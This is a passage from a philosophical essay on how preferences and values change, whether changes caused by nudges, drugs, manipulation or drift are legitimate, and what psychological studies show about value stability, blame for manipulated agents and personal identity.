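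When there are more than two goods, he also assumes, roughly, that if she can improve from x to z by way of y, she can also do so by way of some mixture of x and z. From these assumptions, he proves that people with adaptive preferences can never return to their starting point through a series of steps that are each an improvement.

In a simple case, we can score her satisfaction, and she always gets the most out of a basket once she is used to it. Suppose she is used to A, which gives her 5 points, and B would give her 6. Once she is used to B, it gives her 7, and C would give her 8. Once she is used to C, it gives her 9. Her score rises at every stage, so she can't end up back at A, which gives her at most 5.

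He also proves a result in the other direction. Suppose improving steps never form a circle, and what a person eventually buys on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then a fixed ranking, V, underlies her changing preferences, and she can get from x to y by improving steps exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) summarizes the theory as saying that improving sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

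This is an elegant answer to the worry that changing preferences make progress meaningless, but it doesn't show that approved steps lead to a good outcome. V ranks y above x because the steps lead from x to y. If we treat money and peacefulness as Gandhi's two goods, his slide need never circle back, so V would rank the rich murderer above the poorer pacifist simply because the pills lead from one to the other.

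Von Weizsäcker relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom to treat such a sequence as an improvement. It holds that people who can choose between an improving sequence and staying as they are will prefer the sequence, even though they know it will change their preferences. He considers this a weak assumption that everyday life supports. The axiom is plausible for furniture or food, but Gandhi would take no pills if his only other choice were the full course.

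Von Weizsäcker accepts that small steps can also leave people stuck. A smoker may be able to live better on the same budget, but if every small move towards that life feels worse at first, she will stay where she is. He thinks the same happens to countries. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and he suspects two of the three could do better.

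He uses this idea to judge advertising. Economists traditionally called persuasive advertising a waste because they measured it by the tastes people had before they saw it. He asks why the earlier tastes should be the true ones. On his proposal, an advertisement might be illegitimate if it keeps people at a worse resting place than the one they would otherwise have settled at, as cigarette advertising may do. The proposal has the advantage of not depending on approval at any particular time. But it depends on V instead, and no one who objects to the murderous Gandhi should use V to decide what is better.

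### "As judged by themselves"

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that officials who steer people's choices should aim to make them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains that this test is meant to limit the paternalism of nudges, not to show that they aren't paternalistic. A satnav, for example, is designed to find a better route than the driver would, but to a destination she chooses.

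The test works well for people who already know what they want. Luke has heart disease and forgets his medicines, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets help him quit. Cases like Ted's may be common, since 70 per cent of the roughly 200 people Sunstein surveyed online said they had some problem with self-control.

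Mary has no such settled preference. Her health insurer could automatically put her in a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover, and she would like either equally once she was in it, with no wish to switch. The test therefore doesn't settle which plan the insurer should choose, though it still rules out any plan she would dislike. Sunstein thinks someone then has to consider directly what would be good for her. He admits that the test isn't entirely comforting when officials have changed what people like, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero has come to love Big Brother.

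Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, describes part of an exchange about Mary between Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden objects that if her judgement depends on the context, we can't use it to choose the context.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the same difficulty arises for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. Pettigrew's would-be adopter gives his present life a 10, and if he adopted, he would give life as a parent a 10 too. A nudge towards adoption and a nudge away from it would therefore both pass the test.

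The man whose government covertly pushed him into adopting raises a more serious problem. Unlike Mary, he had a settled preference, and the nudge went against it. As Pettigrew states it, the test is whether someone who knows how an influence worked is happy with both the influence and the decision. This man is, but Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Nudging for changing selves* that he approves of the nudge only because it changed his values. A shorter piece with the same title adds that the government can no longer claim to have helped him towards his own ends, because it changed those ends.

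Perhaps we are asking him the wrong question. He can hardly wish that the government had left him alone, since he would then have had no life with this child. But he can love the child and still think the government had no right to do what it did. If the test were whether the government had that right, many people in his position would say it failed. But his answer would then depend on what he thinks governments may do to people rather than on whether he is better off.

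### Nobody constant to ask

Pettigrew calls the underlying difficulty the problem of the fractured self. On many accounts of autonomy, a person can be autonomous even if outside causes shaped her preferences, as long as she would endorse those preferences on reflection. But what she would endorse depends partly on her preferences, and these change. If people must endorse a preference while they have it, an addict who accepts his addiction counts as autonomous. If they must endorse it at some earlier time, many people transformed by parenthood don't. The same choice arises for Christman's test, as it did in the case of the police recruit.

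Pettigrew suspects that there is a more fundamental problem than which time to choose. Some accounts of autonomy assume that a single, constant self directs a person's life and judges their preferences. If those preferences change many times, it may be hard to find any such self.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson suggests that it isn't enough to ask how well a person's desires match her life at each time, whatever the desires are. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, so he would be more satisfied over his lifetime if he took the pill.

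*Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* gives a gentler example. Faith could become an astronaut, or she could take a pill and become a pilot. Either way, she would spend a long future doing just what she wanted. If that is all that matters, she has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut.

John Rawls called people who reason like this "bare persons", because they would give up any attachment or loyalty for the promise of more satisfaction. It is hard to see how someone could love Sam and also be willing to give Sam up for enough television.

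One response is that satisfying a desire is good for someone, but giving her a new desire in order to satisfy it adds nothing. We would then count only the desires she will have whatever we do. This answers both Arneson's pill and the psychologists' offer to make Sally's later self score her life as a killer at 100. But it would also mean that the would-be adopter should ignore the love he would come to feel for his child, which seems too strict.

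Another response is that lives with such different desires can't be compared. Arneson notes that, if so, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. Most people would surely be sad for him, even if he was enjoying the television.

### Before, after, or both

Two more cases help show how much a person's approval counts toward making a change legitimate. The post that introduced Gandhi's murder pill also describes Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He refuses a permanent cure without side effects because he believes it would leave him with the delusion that everything is fine. erratio asks why we feel differently about Charlie and Gandhi, since each is protecting his future self from what he now considers a mistake. One reader suggested that Charlie might accept the cure for his family's sake. *Autonomy, Value, and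 Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. He goes through conditioning that gives him the motivation he lacked.

The table shows whether each person approves of the whole change before and after it happens.

| Change | Beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's operation | No | Yes |
| Gandhi's full course of pills | No | Yes |
| The covert push into adoption | No | Yes |
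| Charlie's cure, if he had it | No | Yes |
| Puberty, for the ten-year-old who finds romance disgusting | No | Yes |
| Hansel's conditioning | Yes | Yes |
| Tracy's machine | Yes | Presumably not |

The first five rows are identical, yet few people would judge all five cases the same way. Nobody thinks puberty is illegitimate, and even someone who wouldn't force the cure on Charlie is unlikely to regard his recovered hope as alien to him. So a rule based only on whether people approve before and after a change can't condemn Sally's operation without also condemning puberty.

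Approval beforehand is the natural standard for surgery, which requires the patient's consent. Applied to changes in values, it gives the right answer about Sally, and about Hansel, whose new motivation most people would call his own. But it would forbid Charlie's cure and much of growing up. It would also allow the young, vengeful Tracy to impose on her kind older self a desire that only the younger Tracy wanted. And if Paul is right that nobody can know in advance what a transformative experience is like, people who approve of one beforehand don't fully know what they are approving.

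If we ask only afterwards whether the person approves, we get Charlie and the ten-year-old right, but we have to accept Sally's operation, the covert push into adoption, and Arneson's pill. We would also condemn some changes that seem proper. Suppose a woman reads her way out of her religion by following arguments that she still thinks are sound. She misses the comfort of believing and often wishes she had never opened the books. She regrets what she lost, but that doesn't show that anything was wrong with how the change came about.

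Requiring approval at both times is safer. It excludes Sally's operation, the push into adoption and Tracy's machine, but still allows Hansel's conditioning. However, it forbids everything that either standard forbids alone, including both Charlie's cure and the woman's loss of faith. It would also rule out most drift, because people rarely see drift coming and so can't approve of it in advance. And a manipulator could get around the requirement in two stages. If the psychologists had first slipped Sally a drug that made her curious about cruelty, she might have consented to the operation.

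We could instead ask what the person would approve if he were better informed. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. With that knowledge, Gandhi would still refuse the murder pill, but Charlie might accept the cure if he could vividly imagine being glad to wake up one morning.

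But information doesn't settle which desires the informed person should start from. The reluctant adopter could know everything about parenthood and still prefer his friends and his evening club, while the father he later becomes will choose the child on the same information. Each favours the life he already has. For the adopter, then, applying Sidgwick's standard amounts to asking him beforehand, with better information.

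An outside observer wouldn't have this problem, because the change doesn't affect her own values. However, if she judges by whether the new values are good, she will approve of the psychologists breaking into Ruth's house to make Ruth kinder. If she judges by how the change came about, she needs some reason to accept Charlie's cure and reject Sally's operation. She might say that depression had hidden from Charlie what was worth living for, whereas nothing about killing had been hidden from Sally. If that is a good reason, it holds even without anyone's approval.

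## What the evidence shows about how values change and how people judge it

Much of this dispute depends on facts that psychologists can check. On the historical view, a drifted value is more acceptable if the person's own judgement helped produce it, so it matters how often that happens. Philosophers on every side also rely on guesses about how readers will react to their cases.

### Changing with and without thought

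In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose a model in which values can change by an automatic route or an effortful one. They treat a value as a structure in memory that affects what a person notices and how she interprets it. These structures resist change because people tend to forget events that don't fit them, or reinterpret those events to fit.

On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a different value to mind without the person noticing. In one example, a woman has just moved from a collectivist country to an individualist one, and her flatmate suggests a day at a spa. The flatmate speaks the local language, which the newcomer associates with enjoyment, so she thinks about the pleasure rather than the expense. One such invitation won't change her values for long, but hundreds of similar moments might.

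On the effortful route, a person notices that something challenges one of her values, thinks it over, and may revise the value. Bardi and Goodwin believe that people rarely do this unprompted. Experimenters have found that merely asking people to write down their reasons for a value can change how important they say it is, unless they already have arguments for it.

Much of the evidence for the automatic route concerns brief effects. Chinese speakers of English who answered a values questionnaire in English gave more weight to individualist values than those who answered it in Chinese. British students who imagined having a child gave more weight to caring for others. Bardi and Goodwin expect such effects to fade unless the prompt keeps recurring, as it does for an immigrant or a parent, but the claim that repetition makes them last is the least tested part of the model.

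Bardi and Goodwin don't estimate how much ordinary drift passes through reflection. They say that people seldom think about their values, and that direct persuasion probably accounts for only a minority of changes, because people resist it. If they are right, a lot of drift involves little conscious reflection, and it could easily be most of it. But this is inferred from a model rather than measured.

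The evidence also doesn't show that most drift bypasses people's judgement. In a ten-year study that Bardi and Goodwin describe, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work came to value self-direction more. Some may simply have absorbed the value from the job, while others may have discovered, without deliberating, that they were good at making decisions and liked it. The historical view treats these two groups differently, but researchers can't distinguish them with a questionnaire.

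Even when people think hard about their values, their reasoning may not be what changes them. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank their values and then gave them an unflattering interpretation of the ranking, such as that it showed they were selfish. Many changed their rankings. But how much they changed didn't depend on how valid they found the information, or on whether they accepted the interpretation of their own values. The exercise made them think, but their assessment of what they were told seems to have had little influence on the result.

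### Police trainees, students and migrants

Pettigrew describes a police recruit who slowly becomes more conformist, as he says recruits nearly always do. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) tested a very similar claim in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. They gave trainees in an English police force a values questionnaire in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers. Thirty-nine people completed it both times.

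In their second week, before they had seen much police work, British police trainees already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons of their age. Nine months later, none of these values had changed reliably on average. The officers' values seem to have suited the job because people with those values chose to join (self-selection), not because recruits took on the values of their new surroundings (socialisation).

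This small study could detect a medium-sized change but not a slight one, and nine months is a short time in a police career. The averages may also hide changes in individuals. How much trainees valued security at the start barely predicted how much they valued it later (a correlation of 0.12). Bardi and colleagues think this may be because police work can make people value security either more or less, since officers protect the public's safety but risk their own. There could be recruits like the one Pettigrew describes, but they may be less typical than he suggests.

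The same team followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university from their first year to their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. The gap didn't widen reliably over the next two years. To check whether it had formed in the first few weeks of university, the researchers also questioned 107 applicants eight to eleven months before their courses began, and found the same gap.

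There were hints of change in some students. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more, but it isn't clear whether their career plans caused this change or resulted from it.

Polish migrants to Britain showed clearer signs of socialisation, although their values, too, fitted the new setting early on. Bardi and colleagues suggest this is because migration changes so much at once. A police officer who values independence can pursue it at weekends, but a migrant has a new job, language, neighbourhood and set of friends, and may find nowhere to act on an old value.

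Self-selection gives the historical view another reason to accept many drifted values. If people tend to choose surroundings that suit them, their earlier values have some influence over how those surroundings then change them. Psychologists found this pattern in agreeableness, a personality trait. Young people who joined the army were less agreeable than their peers before they enlisted, and became even less agreeable afterwards. But Sally's earlier values had no influence over what happened to her. Self-selection is also a weaker reason to accept the drifted values of a refugee or a child, who has little choice about where to live.

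Adult values are fairly stable. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a longitudinal study, found that over three years people kept their positions relative to one another nearly as well on values as on personality traits. Values can still drift when relative positions hold, because if everyone moves two points in the same direction, nobody changes places. As people in the study got older, they became less materialistic and less self-interested, and adopted more of what the study calls mature values.

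If that is typical, drift mostly changes people in ways that others approve of. This makes it harder to tell whether we accept drift because of how it works or because it so rarely produces anyone like Sally.

Drifted values also tend to fit together. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which compatible values rose or fell together, while conflicting values moved in opposite directions. So when Sally finds that her new desire fits her other new values, she is in much the same position as someone whose values have drifted, because neither can tell from the fit whether the change was good.

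### Blaming people whom others have steered

In experiments on manipulation, people read a short story and rate the person in it. In 2012 the philosopher Chandra Sripada described a man who kills a woman after an evil scientist has indoctrinated him. Participants thought he was less free and less responsible than a man whom the scientist had planned to indoctrinate but never did. Sripada traced the difference to two other judgements: whether the killing reflected the kind of person the man truly was, and whether the indoctrination had distorted the information available to him. Both concern the state of the manipulated man's mind, so defenders of the bypassing view can welcome them, as can defenders of the present-structure view, up to a point.

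*Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) examines manipulation through people's circumstances rather than direct changes to their minds. In its main story, a government destroys food stores, causing a severe shortage, and hungry workers raid a village across the border, stealing food and killing people. The government destroys the stores on purpose to bring about the raid in one version, and by accident in the other. The workers are equally hungry in both versions and know nothing about the government's intentions. The 78 participants still blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average blame rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the destruction was accidental.

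In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack the village of Shaki, and only the outcome varied. People blamed the workers less when they attacked Shaki (3.89 on average) than when they attacked another village, Nobi (4.27). The difference is small (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and it may not be due only to whether the attack matched the plan, because the government also failed to foresee the attack on Nobi.

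De Marco and Cyr expected Sally's excuse to be just as good if she killed Henry instead of George. Phillips and Shaw's result suggests that many people would find her excuse slightly weaker.

Participants seem to have seen the workers as controlled from a distance. The idea that the government absorbs some of the workers' blame doesn't fit the data, because participants blamed the government equally for the attacks on Shaki and Nobi. In later experiments with several stories, the workers and their counterparts got less blame the more participants thought the third party had *made* them do it. How strongly participants condemned the third party didn't explain the reduction. Participants also didn't think the circumstances had put the workers under more pressure when somebody had created those circumstances deliberately.

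Bypassing can't explain these results, because the workers assessed their situation and decided what to do about it. They are more like Ernie than Sally, since the government arranged what they would face without bypassing their judgement. The results are good evidence that people care about a manipulator's intentions in themselves, as Waller's principle says they should.

### Adding one feature at a time

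Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, directly compared intentions with bypassing. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 Americans recruited online, using six stories. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks a table into another man, killing him. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes a businessman who would rather kill someone than be scalded.

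Participants rated the businessman from 1 to 7 for moral responsibility, free will, blame and causing the death, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. His average was 5.74 in the pigeon case and 3.52 in the case of the tourist and his pill. The other six experiments added the differences between the two cases one at a time.

| What each experiment added | Rating without it | Rating with it |
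|---|---|---|
| A human being starts the chain, not an animal, object or robot | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| That human acts on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| He foresees what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| He intends the second person to do it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He intends the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He achieves it by bypassing | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The businessman's role also varied between experiments, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable. The first three differences were not statistically reliable. Each of the tourist's intentions reduced the rating by about half a point or less. Bypassing reduced it by 1.79 points and was the only addition that took it below the midpoint of 4.

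Both views therefore have some support. Intentions affect people's judgments even without bypassing, as the manipulator-focused view predicts, but much less than bypassing does. People may count two excuses, a large one for what happened to the person's mind and a small one for having been part of somebody's plan. That would be untidy as a philosophical theory, but it fits the data better than either view alone.

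One problem is that the businessman in the story with the nut was already willing to kill someone to avoid a scalding. The drugged businessman may have been perfectly decent until he drank his coffee. Participants could be excusing him because the murder was out of character, which is Sripada's explanation, and not because of the route by which he came to want it. (Mele's condition on responsibility mentions both.)

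Bypassing also affected the four ratings unequally. The free will rating fell from 5.23 to 2.78, more than the ratings for moral responsibility (5.48 to 3.58) or blame (5.30 to 3.61). This fits John Martin Fischer's suggestion that readers mainly notice a loss of autonomy, although most participants evidently thought that responsibility was reduced too.

Participants' ratings varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.63 for the drugged businessman, so many must have rated him above the midpoint. Frankfurt's opinion of such cases is unusual among philosophers who write about them, but may be more common among other people.

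Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's intentions. People who want something tend to find another way when the first one fails, so a killing that the tourist has planned depends more on his intentions and less on the businessman's. Bypassing weakens the businessman's link to the death further. This explanation is close to Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source, devised to defend a manipulator-focused view. Opponents of the bypassing view would therefore welcome it, even though the experiment provides the best evidence for that view.

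### A tumour instead of a scientist

In all of Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, whoever bypassed the businessman's judgement did it on purpose. None of the experiments included a version in which the pigeon drops the pill. That version would correspond to Natalie's storm, and the two views differ most on it.

In a 2013 study, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, the philosopher Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases about Professor Plum and varied whether an intentional agent or a brain tumour caused Plum's state of mind. The tumour reduced people's ratings of Plum's responsibility significantly less than the agent did. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only when someone manipulated Plum directly and on purpose.

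This finding fits poorly with the bypassing view, which excuses both men equally if the tumour and the agent did the same thing to their minds. The finding suggests that people would excuse Natalie less than Sally, but it doesn't show that they would hold Natalie fully responsible. De Marco and Cyr expected only that many people would excuse Natalie, which could still be true.

These stories also leave out much of what makes Sally's case difficult. The businessman acts on a sudden desire within moments of drinking his coffee. Unlike Sally, he has neither a complete set of new values nor time to think the desire over. If he had both, people might be more willing to hold him responsible, or they might feel that even less of his original self was left.

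### When people say someone is no longer the same

Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage" because his character had changed. Experiments suggest that most people would also see a change in moral character as a change in who someone is. In 2014 the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked participants to imagine changes in another person's traits. Participants thought that changes in moral traits, such as empathy, altered who the person was more than changes in memory, personality, preferences, perception or the body did. In studies published in 2015, Strohminger and Nichols found that people associated the loss of moral faculties, but not amnesia, with a change of identity.

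If these judgements are a guide to identity, Sally's lost kindness should count for much more than her surviving memories. Parfit's measure of connectedness doesn't give it that importance unless we add weights, and the experiments give us a reason to add them.

But people see some moral beliefs as more central to who they are than others. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked 103 people to imagine taking a pill that changed one thing about them. Participants rated how much the pill would change who they were, on a scale from 0 (the same person) to 100 (completely different). The average rating was 41 for a widely shared moral belief, such as whether murder is wrong; 35 for a controversial one, such as their view of abortion; 36 for a memory; and 28 for a preference. The difference between shared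 moral beliefs and memories was not statistically reliable.

In further experiments, the changes people thought would most affect their relationships were also the ones they thought would most affect their identity. A person who changes her mind about abortion may lose a few friends, but if she decided that murder is acceptable, she would probably lose nearly all of them. So when people say that someone is no longer herself, they may partly mean that they could no longer have a relationship with her.

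Every average was below 50, even though a pill had caused the change. Participants seem not to have thought that changing a single belief with a drug would make them a different person, but Sally's psychologists changed far more than one belief.

### Getting better and getting worse

In these experiments, the direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. The philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people versions of Gage's story in which he either improved or deteriorated. Participants were more inclined to think he was still the same man if he had improved, according to the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*.

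Vilius Dranseika, a commenter at the symposium, wondered whether getting worse might simply look like a bigger change. He had asked people in a small pilot study to rate how much Gage had changed, but nearly everyone chose a number near the top of the scale in both versions, so he couldn't tell.

Tobia and Dranseika also discussed whether people expect human beings to develop along a certain path. A two-year-old who speaks in two-word sentences and grows into an eloquent adult changes enormously, but we don't doubt that he is the same person. We might hesitate more if an eloquent adult gradually lost his language until he spoke like a two-year-old. Tobia suspects that identity is threatened by departing from the expected path, not by getting worse as such. The two are hard to separate because the expected path is usually one of improvement.

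Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, found the same pattern when people thought about themselves. They gave 292 people a list of 40 characteristics and asked them to rate whether they would still be themselves if each one changed, from 0 (really myself) to 100 (not at all myself). The average was 27 for improvements and 50 for deteriorations. When the question didn't specify a direction, the average was 44, so people apparently treat an unspecified change much like a bad one.

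Expectations also made a large difference. In the next experiment, 299 people chose characteristics that they expected to improve, worsen or stay the same. When they imagined a characteristic getting worse, they rated the disruption to their sense of self at 72 if they had expected no change, but only 39 if they had expected it to worsen. Imagining an improvement in something they had expected to worsen was about as disruptive as the expected decline, at 43.

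This may help explain why people accept some changes for the worse so calmly. The man who became a boring father, for example, had predicted that he would. It could also explain part of the apparent effect of speed. Sally's change was fast, but it was also a complete surprise to her, and a slow change gives people time to adjust their expectations.

Wishes had a similar effect. When 310 people imagined a characteristic they wanted to improve, they rated its staying the same at 33 and its improving at 15. For people who hope to become kinder or braver, not changing can feel like a small loss of self. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that a person stays most fully herself by keeping her current values.

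### What the ratings can and cannot settle

If direction has such a strong effect, people's judgements about Sally probably depend partly on whether they approve of her new values. On Parfit's account, direction shouldn't matter, because turning a cruel man kind overnight breaks as many psychological links as turning a kind woman cruel. Someone who thinks that Sally has gone but that the reformed Chuck is still there isn't judging by how many links were broken.

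The symposium's introduction warns that people may be too willing to let the state alter offenders' minds if they think a change for the better leaves a person intact. Several American states and European countries already allow involuntary chemical castration for some sex offenders. The procedure removes an important part of a person's life whether or not society benefits, but people who approve of the result may not see it that way.

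A better test would vary the cause and speed of a change while keeping the result the same. Participants could read about someone who becomes a killer because of psychologists, a storm or her own experiences, either in one night or over ten years. Others would read the same stories about someone who becomes kind, as Ruth did. The bypassing view predicts that, in both sets of stories, the new values will seem more her own when they come from her experiences than when they come from the storm or the psychologists. The manipulator-focused view predicts that they will seem least her own when psychologists caused the change. The results view predicts that only whether she becomes kind or a killer will matter.

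Suppose Sally and Ruth had identical operations, and people said that Sally's cruelty was not her own but Ruth's kindness was. Defenders of the historical view could no longer cite the judgment about Sally as straightforward support. They would need to show that people would still make that judgment, to some extent, without the horror of the murder.

They could still keep their view, because the participants might be wrong. A defender could say that people overlook what was done to Ruth because they like how she turned out. Someone who judges changes by their results could reply that people are right to care about how she turned out, and that the surgery has distracted the philosophers. The ratings are consistent with both positions, so they can't settle the disagreement.

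Murray and Lombrozo conclude that ordinary intuitions don't support both premises of Pereboom's argument at once. They point out that people withhold responsibility from a manipulated killer only when someone has bypassed his mental states, and that determinism as such doesn't involve bypassing. The cases in which people excuse the killer therefore differ from ordinary determinism in just the respect they care about. Pereboom could answer that the pill merely makes it obvious that the businessman's desire came from causes beyond his control, and that we fail to notice the same thing about ourselves. Asking more people to rate the businessman wouldn't show whether they are right to treat manipulation differently from ordinary determinism.
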